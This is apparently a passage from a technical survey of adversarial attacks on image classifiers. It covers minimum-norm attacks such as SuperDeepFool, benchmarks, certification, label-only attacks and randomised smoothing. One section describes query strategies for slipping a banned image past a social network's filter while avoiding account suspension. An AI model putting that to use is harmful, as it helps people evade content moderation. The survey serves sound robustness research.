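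Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that neither proposition covers the two operations combined. Neither guarantees the shortest perturbation, either. The evidence for SuperDeepFool is therefore experimental. The first experiment compared several ways of alternating the operations on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Version | Median ℓ2 length | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
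| 1 DeepFool step, then 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 DeepFool step, then 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 DeepFool steps, then 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, then 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

The last version, which became the standard one, cut the median perturbation length by a third but required about twice as many gradients. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated projections work less well because each one shortens the perturbation and can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

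### Other minimum-norm attacks

Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation are called minimum-norm attacks. Most of DeepFool's successors use general optimisation methods:

- **Carlini–Wagner** minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a term that rewards a wrong label. It has to search for a good weight as well, which makes it very slow.
- **DDN** (decoupled direction and norm) keeps the perturbation at a chosen length while it uses the gradient to improve the direction, and adjusts that length as it goes.
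- **FMN** (fast minimum-norm), which Pintor, Roli and colleagues introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends DDN to other norms. As *HO-FMN* (2024) explains, FMN multiplies the size limit by 1 − γ if the current perturbation fools the network and by 1 + γ if it doesn't. With a limit of 1 and γ = 0.1, the next limit is 0.9 or 1.1.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) is the closest to DeepFool. It also uses a linear approximation of the boundary, but its projections keep the point close to the original image.
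- **ALMA** (augmented Lagrangian method) turns the requirement of a wrong label into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during the search.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all of these with SuperDeepFool. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations, with the number of gradients per image in brackets. The CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-28-10 and both ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s.

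| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
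| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool found the shortest perturbations on all three networks, but they were only about 0.01 shorter than the best rival's. It had a clearer advantage in computation, needing between a quarter and a half as many gradients as ALMA. On the CIFAR-10 network it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 for FMN, the next fastest of the newer attacks, and 735 for Carlini–Wagner.

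SuperDeepFool did not always find the smallest perturbations. On an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, ALMA's median perturbation size was 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, while SuperDeepFool's was 1.37 with 52. DeepFool's median was 5.31, and Carlini–Wagner fooled the network on fewer than 5% of images.

A weak attack can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding max-pooling raised DeepFool's estimate of the median distance to the boundary from 0.40 to 0.90. SuperDeepFool's estimate rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, so most of the apparent benefit arose because DeepFool overestimated the distance by more when the network used max-pooling.

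A fast attack is also useful for adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on SuperDeepFool's perturbed images for another 60. Their network was more accurate on unaltered images than a published network trained on DDN's perturbations (90.8% against about 89%), and its median distance to the decision boundary was larger (1.01 against 0.73, as measured by SuperDeepFool).

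The new network was also more robust to AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, but its lead varied. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, its robust accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 29.6% for the other network. With ℓ2 perturbations, it led by 6.7 percentage points at a limit of 0.4 and by 0.6 points at a limit of 0.5. These tests used 1,000 images, and the two networks came from different research groups, so the attack used in training may not explain the whole difference.

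### Which attacks lead now?

New attacks usually look best in their developers' own tests, where the networks, code and computing budgets vary from paper to paper. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one evaluation of the network or one gradient computation.

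They scored each attack on its "optimality". For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found. An attack scores 100% if it matches that minimum on every image. Its score drops the further its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size lies above the curve for these smallest perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for the highest score for ℓ2 perturbations, 92.9%. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. Cinà and colleagues ran it at a series of size limits to find the smallest that worked. A variant of APGD that tries several target classes had the highest score for ℓ∞, 97.6%. On ImageNet, DDN again scored highest for ℓ2 and the APGD variant for ℓ∞. DeepFool had one of the lowest ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10, at 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another.

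An attack's score depended almost as much on its implementation as on the attack itself. For ℓ2 perturbations on ImageNet, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%, partly because they used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors in several libraries. A poor published result for an attack may therefore be due more to the software than to the method.

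In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks from seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and their own version of APGD. They added attacks to a set one at a time, according to how much each improved the result per query. They chose the sets using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

With 12,000 queries per image, their sets came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known perturbations on all 13 networks for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. At its usual ℓ∞ limits, however, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

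The best choice now is therefore a combination of attacks. For ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues combine ALMA, a related penalty method called PDGD, and their version of APGD. They leave out DDN, even though it led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking of single attacks. An attack adds little to a combination if it does well on the same images as the others.

Neither benchmark tested SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its lead comes from its developers' experiments. The benchmarks aren't fully independent either, because the AttackBench team includes developers of DDN, ALMA and FMN, and three of FMN's developers also worked on the 2026 study.

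### Upper and lower bounds on the distance

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so running more attacks can lower the estimate but never raise it. The same is true of estimates of robust accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new defence already looks weaker after 4,000 queries per image than an established one does after 12,000, further queries can only lower its measured robustness. Researchers can then safely reject the new defence if the goal is to beat the established one's published figure, though the established defence's true robustness could be lower than that figure.

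The upper bound can be very loose when a defence causes gradient masking. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps whenever the set of largest values changes, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output at nearby points. The table gives each attack's best ℓ2 result on this network, counting only versions of the attack that fooled the network on more than 90% of images.

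| Attack | Images fooled | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 100% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 100% | 83.2% |
| ALMA | 100% | 37.6% |
| FAB | 94% | 1.4% |
| DeepFool | 92% | 1.2% |

DeepFool fooled the network on almost every image, but its perturbations were far longer than necessary. A high fooling rate is therefore not evidence that the measured distances are accurate. FAB failed in much the same way, probably because it relies on the same linear approximation. In both attacks, the step length depends on the gradient's length. APGD and DDN use the gradient mainly for its direction and set the step length separately, a feature that Cinà and colleagues found in nearly all the top attacks. SuperDeepFool includes DeepFool's steps, and its developers acknowledge that gradient masking affects it too.

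AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four different attacks in sequence and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of APGD with different loss functions. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. The third attack is FAB. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, so it needs no gradients.

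AutoAttack combines four attacks but can still miss perturbations that fool a network. On one defended ImageNet network with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, it left 20.3% of images correctly classified, whereas Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks left 15.5%. But their combination contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it cannot properly test defences that mask gradients.

AutoAttack also requires a lot of computation, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced one of its APGD attacks with SuperDeepFool. This reduced the number of gradients computed by 23% to 65% on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was the same or lower on five networks, but on the sixth it was 68.4% instead of 67.6%, so the faster version missed some perturbations that the original found.

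Certification gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. The simplest method uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. Suppose the top class leads the second-highest by 0.3, and its lead over any other class cannot shrink by more than 0.5 per unit of perturbation length. A perturbation must then have a length of at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to change the label. If an attack finds one of length 1.0 that does so, the distance to the boundary is between 0.6 and 1.0.

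Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel value, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and works layer by layer, computing the range that each value in the next layer could take. If the original class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation within the starting ranges can change the label.

These ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats values as independent when they aren't. If two units both equal the same pixel value, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the certified distance can be much smaller than the true one unless training has kept the ranges narrow. Randomised smoothing avoids layer-by-layer ranges, but it certifies a modified classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

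### Few pixels and geometric transformations

SparseFool, which Apostolos Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced in 2018, looks for perturbations that change as few pixels as possible. Minimising the ℓ0 norm directly would mean trying a huge number of pixel combinations, so it minimises the ℓ1 norm, which also favours changing a few values by a lot over changing many values a little.

The algorithm first uses DeepFool to find a point on the boundary and the normal vector there, and treats the boundary as flat. It then changes the input value with the largest weight in the normal vector until the point reaches the flat surface or the value reaches its limit. If the value reaches its limit first, the algorithm moves on to the value with the next largest weight. It repeats the procedure from the new point until the label changes.

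The linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 20 at x = (3, 4). If neither value may go below zero, SparseFool first lowers x₂, which has the larger weight, from 4 to 0. This reduces the score by 16, and lowering x₁ by 4/3 removes the remaining 4. Without the limit, lowering x₂ alone by 5 would have been enough, but clipping x₂ to zero afterwards would leave the score at 4 and the label unchanged.

Newer attacks that change few pixels use gradients more directly. The best ℓ0 attack in AttackBench was σ-zero, which replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can reduce. It scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN came second on both, with 85.3% on CIFAR-10. AttackBench ranked no SparseFool result for ℓ0, so it doesn't show how far SparseFool's perturbations are from the best known ones.

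ManiFool, by Can Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), measures robustness to geometric transformations, such as rotating, shifting or enlarging an image. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change thousands of pixel values, and the change can have a large ℓ2 norm, although a person sees the same object. ManiFool searches only the images that such transformations can produce. These images form a curved surface in the input space, with one dimension for each type of transformation, and ManiFool measures distance along that surface.

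At each step, ManiFool works out how the image would change under a very small rotation, shift or enlargement. Combining this with the gradient shows which mixture of transformations reduces the original class's lead fastest. ManiFool applies a small amount of that mixture and repeats until the label changes. For example, if "cat" leads "dog" by 0.3 and each degree of rotation reduces the lead by 0.05, a linear estimate puts the boundary at a rotation of 6 degrees. ManiFool has to move in small steps because the effect of each degree changes as the image turns. Like DeepFool, it can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one, so it gives an upper bound on the smallest transformation that changes the label.

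### Attacks that see only the label

The attacks described so far need the network's gradients, or at least its scores. An attacker who uses a commercial image-recognition service may see only the final label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only that label, but it originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find a minimal perturbation on large datasets such as ImageNet. GeoDA, which Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Dai introduced in 2020, needs far fewer because it uses queries to estimate the boundary's normal vector.

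Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, describe the estimate that GeoDA shares with several other attacks. The attacker first finds a point x on the boundary, for instance by a binary search between the original image and one with a different label. The attacker then adds n small random vectors δuᵢ to x, one at a time, and records the labels:

normal vector ∝ (1/n) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

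Here φ is +1 if the label differs from the original image's label and −1 if it is the same. The average therefore adds vectors that point across the boundary and subtracts vectors that point back. The parts that run along the boundary mostly cancel out, which leaves an estimate of the normal vector. GeoDA then searches from the original image in that direction until it meets the boundary, and repeats the process from the new point.

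An accurate estimate needs many queries in high dimensions. If the boundary is flat near x, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal vector is about 1/√(1 + πd/(2n)) with n queries in d dimensions. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so even 10,000 queries give a cosine of about 0.2. GeoDA therefore limits the random vectors to a smaller set of mostly smooth patterns, which makes d much smaller.

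Even so, an attacker without gradients needs much larger perturbations. In one setting, Salmani and colleagues allowed the equivalent of roughly 6,700 queries per image, and GeoDA's perturbations had a median ℓ2 length of 2.8 on one ImageNet network and 2.7 on another. SuperDeepFool, using 37 gradients per image, had a median of 0.09 on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. The experiments used different images and settings, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain all of it.

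### Queries with unequal costs

Some queries have worse consequences for an attacker than others. Salmani and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a banned image past a social network's filter. Each post the filter flags counts as a violation, and the network may suspend an account after about ten violations. About half the queries in the usual attacks produce a flag, so the account would last only about 20 posts.

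Earlier "stealthy" attacks reduced the number of flagged queries but gave no weight to unflagged ones. In one case, the attack made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account were limited to 2,400 posts a day and the attacker opened a new account on reaching the limit, the unflagged posts would require about 400 accounts and the flagged ones only 10. Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted total of all queries, counting each flagged query as c* and each unflagged query as 1.

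The new attacks change two parts of the existing ones. The first is the search for the boundary along a line. Binary search tests the midpoint, so the filter rejects about half its queries. The new search counts each rejected query as c* accepted ones. It tests a point closer to the end that the filter accepts, dividing the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : c*. If c* = 9, an accepted query rules out one tenth of the interval, and a rejected query rules out nine tenths. With c* = 1, this is ordinary binary search. At c* = 1,000, the weighted query count for binary search was about 2.5 times that of the new method.

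The second change is to the estimate of the normal vector. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the random samples away from the boundary and into the region that the filter accepts, so that fewer samples are flagged. To make up for the imbalance, they give the rarer flagged samples more weight. If 90% of the samples are accepted, each accepted sample gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged one 0.9.

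They tested both changes on GeoDA and two similar attacks, HSJA and CGBA. A fourth attack, SurFree, doesn't estimate the normal vector, so they could apply only the new search to it. The table gives median ℓ2 lengths on one ImageNet network before and after the changes, with the same total budget for both versions.

| Attack | c* = 5 | c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 5.19 → 3.52 | 17.49 → 7.59 |
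| HSJA | 2.77 → 2.39 | 23.72 → 12.28 |
| GeoDA | 3.21 → 2.80 | 10.80 → 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.42 → 1.33 | 9.97 → 6.23 |

The gains are modest when the costs are similar. At c* = 2, the modified GeoDA was slightly worse than the original on this network, at 2.93 against 2.80. At c* = 100 and 1,000, the new estimate of the normal vector alone shortened the perturbations by 27% to 50% across two networks. The new estimate helped more than the new search because these attacks use most of their queries to estimate the normal vector.

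On a ResNet-50, all four modified attacks also beat the best earlier stealthy attack when a flagged query counted 10,000 or 100,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and even when only flagged queries counted. Salmani and colleagues chose the sampling point and weights by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat around x, and they warn that the estimates may be less accurate for networks where it isn't.

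## Worst-case, random and partly random noise

Random noise can be many times larger than the smallest perturbation that fools a network without changing the label the network gives an image. An image has thousands of dimensions, and almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the decision boundary, so moving the image a long way in such a direction brings it only slightly closer to the boundary.

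In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared worst-case and random noise on ImageNet. A gradient-based attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to ten times as long as the attack's perturbation. For 97.5% of these images, none of the 2,000 changed the label.

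*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies semi-random noise, which lies between random and worst-case noise. The attacker picks the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which means mixing m random patterns in any amounts. With m = 1 this is random noise along a single line, and with m = d it is an ordinary adversarial attack.

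### The linear case

For a linear score f(x) = wᵀx + b, the minimal perturbation has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. If the perturbation must lie in a subspace S, it can change the score only through w_S, the projection of w onto S. The shortest perturbation in S therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w_S‖₂, which is ‖w‖₂/‖w_S‖₂ times the minimal one.

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 20, the minimal perturbation had length 4. If the attacker may change only x₁, then w_S = (3, 0) and the minimal length rises to 20/3 ≈ 6.67. It grows by a factor of √(25/9) = 5/3 because this subspace contains 9/25 of the squared length of w.

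On average, the projection of w onto a random m-dimensional subspace has m/d of the squared length of w. Picking a random subspace for a fixed w is equivalent to keeping the first m coordinates and giving w a random direction. If w has length 1, its d squared coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry each averages 1/d, so the first m add up to m/d on average. An attacker restricted to the subspace therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the minimal one. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528.

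| Dimensions the attacker controls | m/d | Length relative to the minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 388 |
| 10 | 0.007% | 123 |
| 1,505 | 1% | 10 |
| 37,632 | 25% | 2 |
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 |

The perturbations DeepFool found for GoogLeNet averaged 0.0019 times the image's length. By this rule, random noise would have to be about 0.74 times as long as the image to change the label. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation of only 0.019 times the image's length, ten times DeepFool's average. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a tenfold increase may still be invisible in a complex picture.

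The rule gives a typical length, and Fawzi and colleagues proved limits on how far individual subspaces vary from it. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and m = 0.01d, the factor is between 9.2 and 11.0 with a probability of about 98%. For m = 10, the range guaranteed with the same probability is much wider, from 53 to 640. The factor varies even more for a single random line, and its median is about 575, compared with the 388 given by the rule.

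### Curved boundaries

A deep network's decision boundary can curve, and this affects semi-random noise more than a minimal perturbation because semi-random noise has to travel farther to reach the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and m = 0.01d. If the boundary were flat, the attacker would have to travel about 10 units, almost all of it parallel to the boundary. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius 1,000, it moves away from its tangent plane by about 10²/(2 × 1,000) = 0.05 over that stretch, which hardly matters. With a radius of 50, it moves away by 1, as much as the original distance, and the prediction based on a flat boundary fails.

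In general, the boundary shifts by about κ‖r*‖₂ · d/(2m) times the original distance, where κ is the boundary curvature. The √(d/m) rule therefore holds only when κ‖r*‖₂ is small compared with m/d.

Fawzi and colleagues define κ by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the point and stays inside the first class's region, and the largest that does the same in the second class's region. They keep the smaller of the two radii, find its minimum over the whole boundary, and set κ to the reciprocal of that minimum. A flat boundary has κ = 0 because balls of any size fit, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

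This κ also depends on how close separate parts of the boundary are to each other. The largest ball that fits between two parallel flat sheets 2 units apart has radius 1, so κ = 1 even though neither sheet bends. Principal curvatures describe only how the boundary bends in each direction at a single point.

The theorem for nonlinear classifiers requires, for each rival class k that is close enough to matter,

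κ‖rᵏ‖₂ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where rᵏ is the shortest perturbation that reaches class k, and ζ₂ is a correction for chance that is close to 1 when m is large. If this holds, the shortest semi-random perturbation is very likely to be between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m)‖r*‖₂, give or take similar corrections. For m = 0.01d, the balls must have a radius of at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For purely random noise on a 224 × 224 image, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

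The condition applies to each pair of classes separately because the full boundary of a region has corners. Suppose the "cat" region meets "dog" along one flat surface and "fox" along another, and the two surfaces join at an edge. No ball inside the "cat" region can touch that edge, so κ for the whole boundary would be infinite, even though the classifier is linear and the √(d/m) rule holds. The cat–dog boundary by itself continues flat past the edge, so its κ is 0. Fawzi and colleagues also leave out classes so far away that the attacker would reach another class first.

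The theorem assumes smooth boundaries. A network with ReLU units has a boundary made of flat pieces joined at creases, and at a crease the largest ball on one side has radius zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such a network, even if its creases are slight. Experiments are needed to test whether the √(d/m) rule still works there.

### Tests on image networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, including the ImageNet classifiers VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace and used a method similar to DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation inside it and the shortest one overall. They then divided the first length by the second, and the result by √(d/m), so a final value of 1 means the rule holds exactly. The table gives the averages.

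| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The averages were within 10% of the prediction throughout, but individual images varied more when m was small. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 on MNIST, where the subspace has about eight dimensions, and 0.06 to 0.08 on ImageNet, where it has about 1,500.

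The measurements go no lower than subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. For m = 1 and m = 10, Fawzi and colleagues show only one example, a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F mistakes for an artichoke once noise is added. The random noise (m = 1) is plainly visible, and the noise with m = 10 is much fainter. The ratios also depend on the search method, because DeepFool can find perturbations far longer than necessary. These errors cancel only if the perturbations in the subspace and in the full space are too long by the same factor.

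In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the rule with a different attack, projected gradient descent. They used a small MNIST network, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and plotted the attack's success rate against the size limit ε for many values of m. For ℓ2 perturbations, the curves nearly coincided when plotted against ε√(m/d) instead, as the rule predicts.

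The rule also extends to other norms. For a linear classifier and the ℓp norm, the factor √(m/d) becomes (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, q = 1, so the factor is m/d. An attacker who can change only a random 1% of the pixel values therefore needs a limit per value about 100 times larger, since those values carry only about 1% of the sum of the absolute weights. The curves for ℓ∞ also lined up. For ℓ1 the scaling partly broke down, because the largest single weight decides the distance and a random subset of pixels may not include it.

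A semi-random perturbation can be made of words. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d/m of about 228. The rule predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimal length. The perturbation they found combined these words at different strengths and was too faint to see, but it made the network label the picture "pineapple". The subspace wasn't truly random, so this example illustrates the theorem rather than testing it.

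An attacker who chooses the subspace does far better than the rule suggests. Under the rule, an attacker limited to a random ten-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10 would need a perturbation about 17.5 times the minimal length. Paiton and colleagues instead searched for the closest boundary point around each CIFAR-10 image, then for the closest one at right angles to that direction, and so on. Perturbations of length 0.25 along the first direction cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.9%, and perturbations of the same length along the tenth cut it to 10.5%.

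### Judging the curvature from pictures

Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they instead drew two-dimensional slices through the input space around randomly chosen images. Each slice contains the image's minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices look almost straight, except at the corners where several classes meet. In one of the three settings, the curvature of the drawn boundaries was small enough to satisfy the theorem's condition for m = 0.001d.

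These slices can miss the strongest bending, because κ depends on where the boundary curves most and a random direction is unlikely to show it. Paiton and colleagues later measured curvature directly on 50 CIFAR-10 images and found it notably larger in subspaces of adversarial directions than in random ones, so the 2016 pictures probably made the boundary look flatter than it is. This doesn't invalidate the √(d/m) measurements. A random subspace contains mostly the flatter directions, so the rule can hold even where the theorem's condition on κ fails.

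### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

The same geometry works in reverse. If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies of an image that a network mislabels gives the distance to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noise has a total length of about σ√d, but its component along the normal vector has a standard deviation of only σ, whatever the dimension. For an error rate μ below one half, the distance is

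D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, or 24 times that distance.

To test this, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which each image had a 1% error rate, and compared it with the distance that projected gradient descent found. They tested networks with ordinary training and with training on noisy images, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The medians for groups of 50 images mostly lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with boundaries farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the error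 rates in noise, so a strange boundary isn't needed to explain them.

The prediction can be much less accurate for single images. For a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at a distance of 0.189. An attack free to choose any label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

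Sutton and colleagues used noise of a different length, so their finding that random noise rarely changed a label does not necessarily conflict with this. The next table shows the chance that one random perturbation crosses a flat boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

| Noise length relative to the distance | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 24 | 1% |
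| 50 | 13% |

Random noise ten times as long as the distance to the decision boundary almost never crosses it, while noise 24 times as long crosses it once in a hundred tries. Sutton and colleagues proved a similar bound for a flat boundary. If the noise has length up to δ and the boundary is at distance ε, the chance of crossing is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2), which shrinks exponentially as the input dimension d grows.

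Their CIFAR-10 networks were less stable than this. With noise up to ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, at least one of 2,000 tries succeeded on about 41% of the vulnerable test images. A likely reason is that the attack's perturbations were longer than necessary. If the true distance to the boundary was half the length of the attack's perturbation, the noise was up to 20 times that distance, and 2,000 tries would almost always succeed. Curved boundaries may also have contributed.

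Measuring a network's errors in random noise can expose a defence that only hides the network's gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence that works can also fail this test. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but is no more accurate in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat.

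The link also concerns errors on noisy images, which may differ from ordinary test errors. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial image task with a known true boundary between classes. With nearly unlimited training data, the remaining test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

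### Randomised smoothing

The formula of Ford and colleagues estimates a distance and can be wrong if the boundary bends. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the same calculation into a guarantee by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on every copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

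R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed classifier's label.

With two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the formula for a flat boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all networks that give "cat" 99% of the vote at x, the vote falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1.0 lowers that network's vote for "cat" to 63%, which still wins. The vote reaches 50% at a length of 1.16, so R = 1.16. For any other shape of boundary, the vote at that distance is at least as high, so the guarantee needs no assumption about curvature.

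Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples and use a statistical lower limit. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 99.993%, which caps R at 3.8σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius but also obscures more of the image. The original network must also handle heavy noise, so they train it on noisy images. The table shows their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the listed value.

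| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise is inefficient, because it can take exponentially many samples to see even one error on a highly vulnerable image. The objection is sound when noise is used to search for weaknesses in the original network, but randomised smoothing doesn't depend on finding these rare errors, since it certifies the majority vote. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may remain as easy to fool as before.

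### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is still a leading certification method for large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art because it works with any architecture and scales to networks too large for most other methods. Researchers have extended it from ℓ2 perturbations to other norms and to geometric transformations.

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for certification. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image, using up to 100,000 noisy copies of each. It instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then uses a one-time calibration to turn the predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates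 that need less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over images rather than for each image separately.

Accuracy under noise is the other bottleneck. One response is to remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before an ordinary network classifies the picture. The cleaned pictures differ slightly from the real photographs the network learned from, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct this mismatch.

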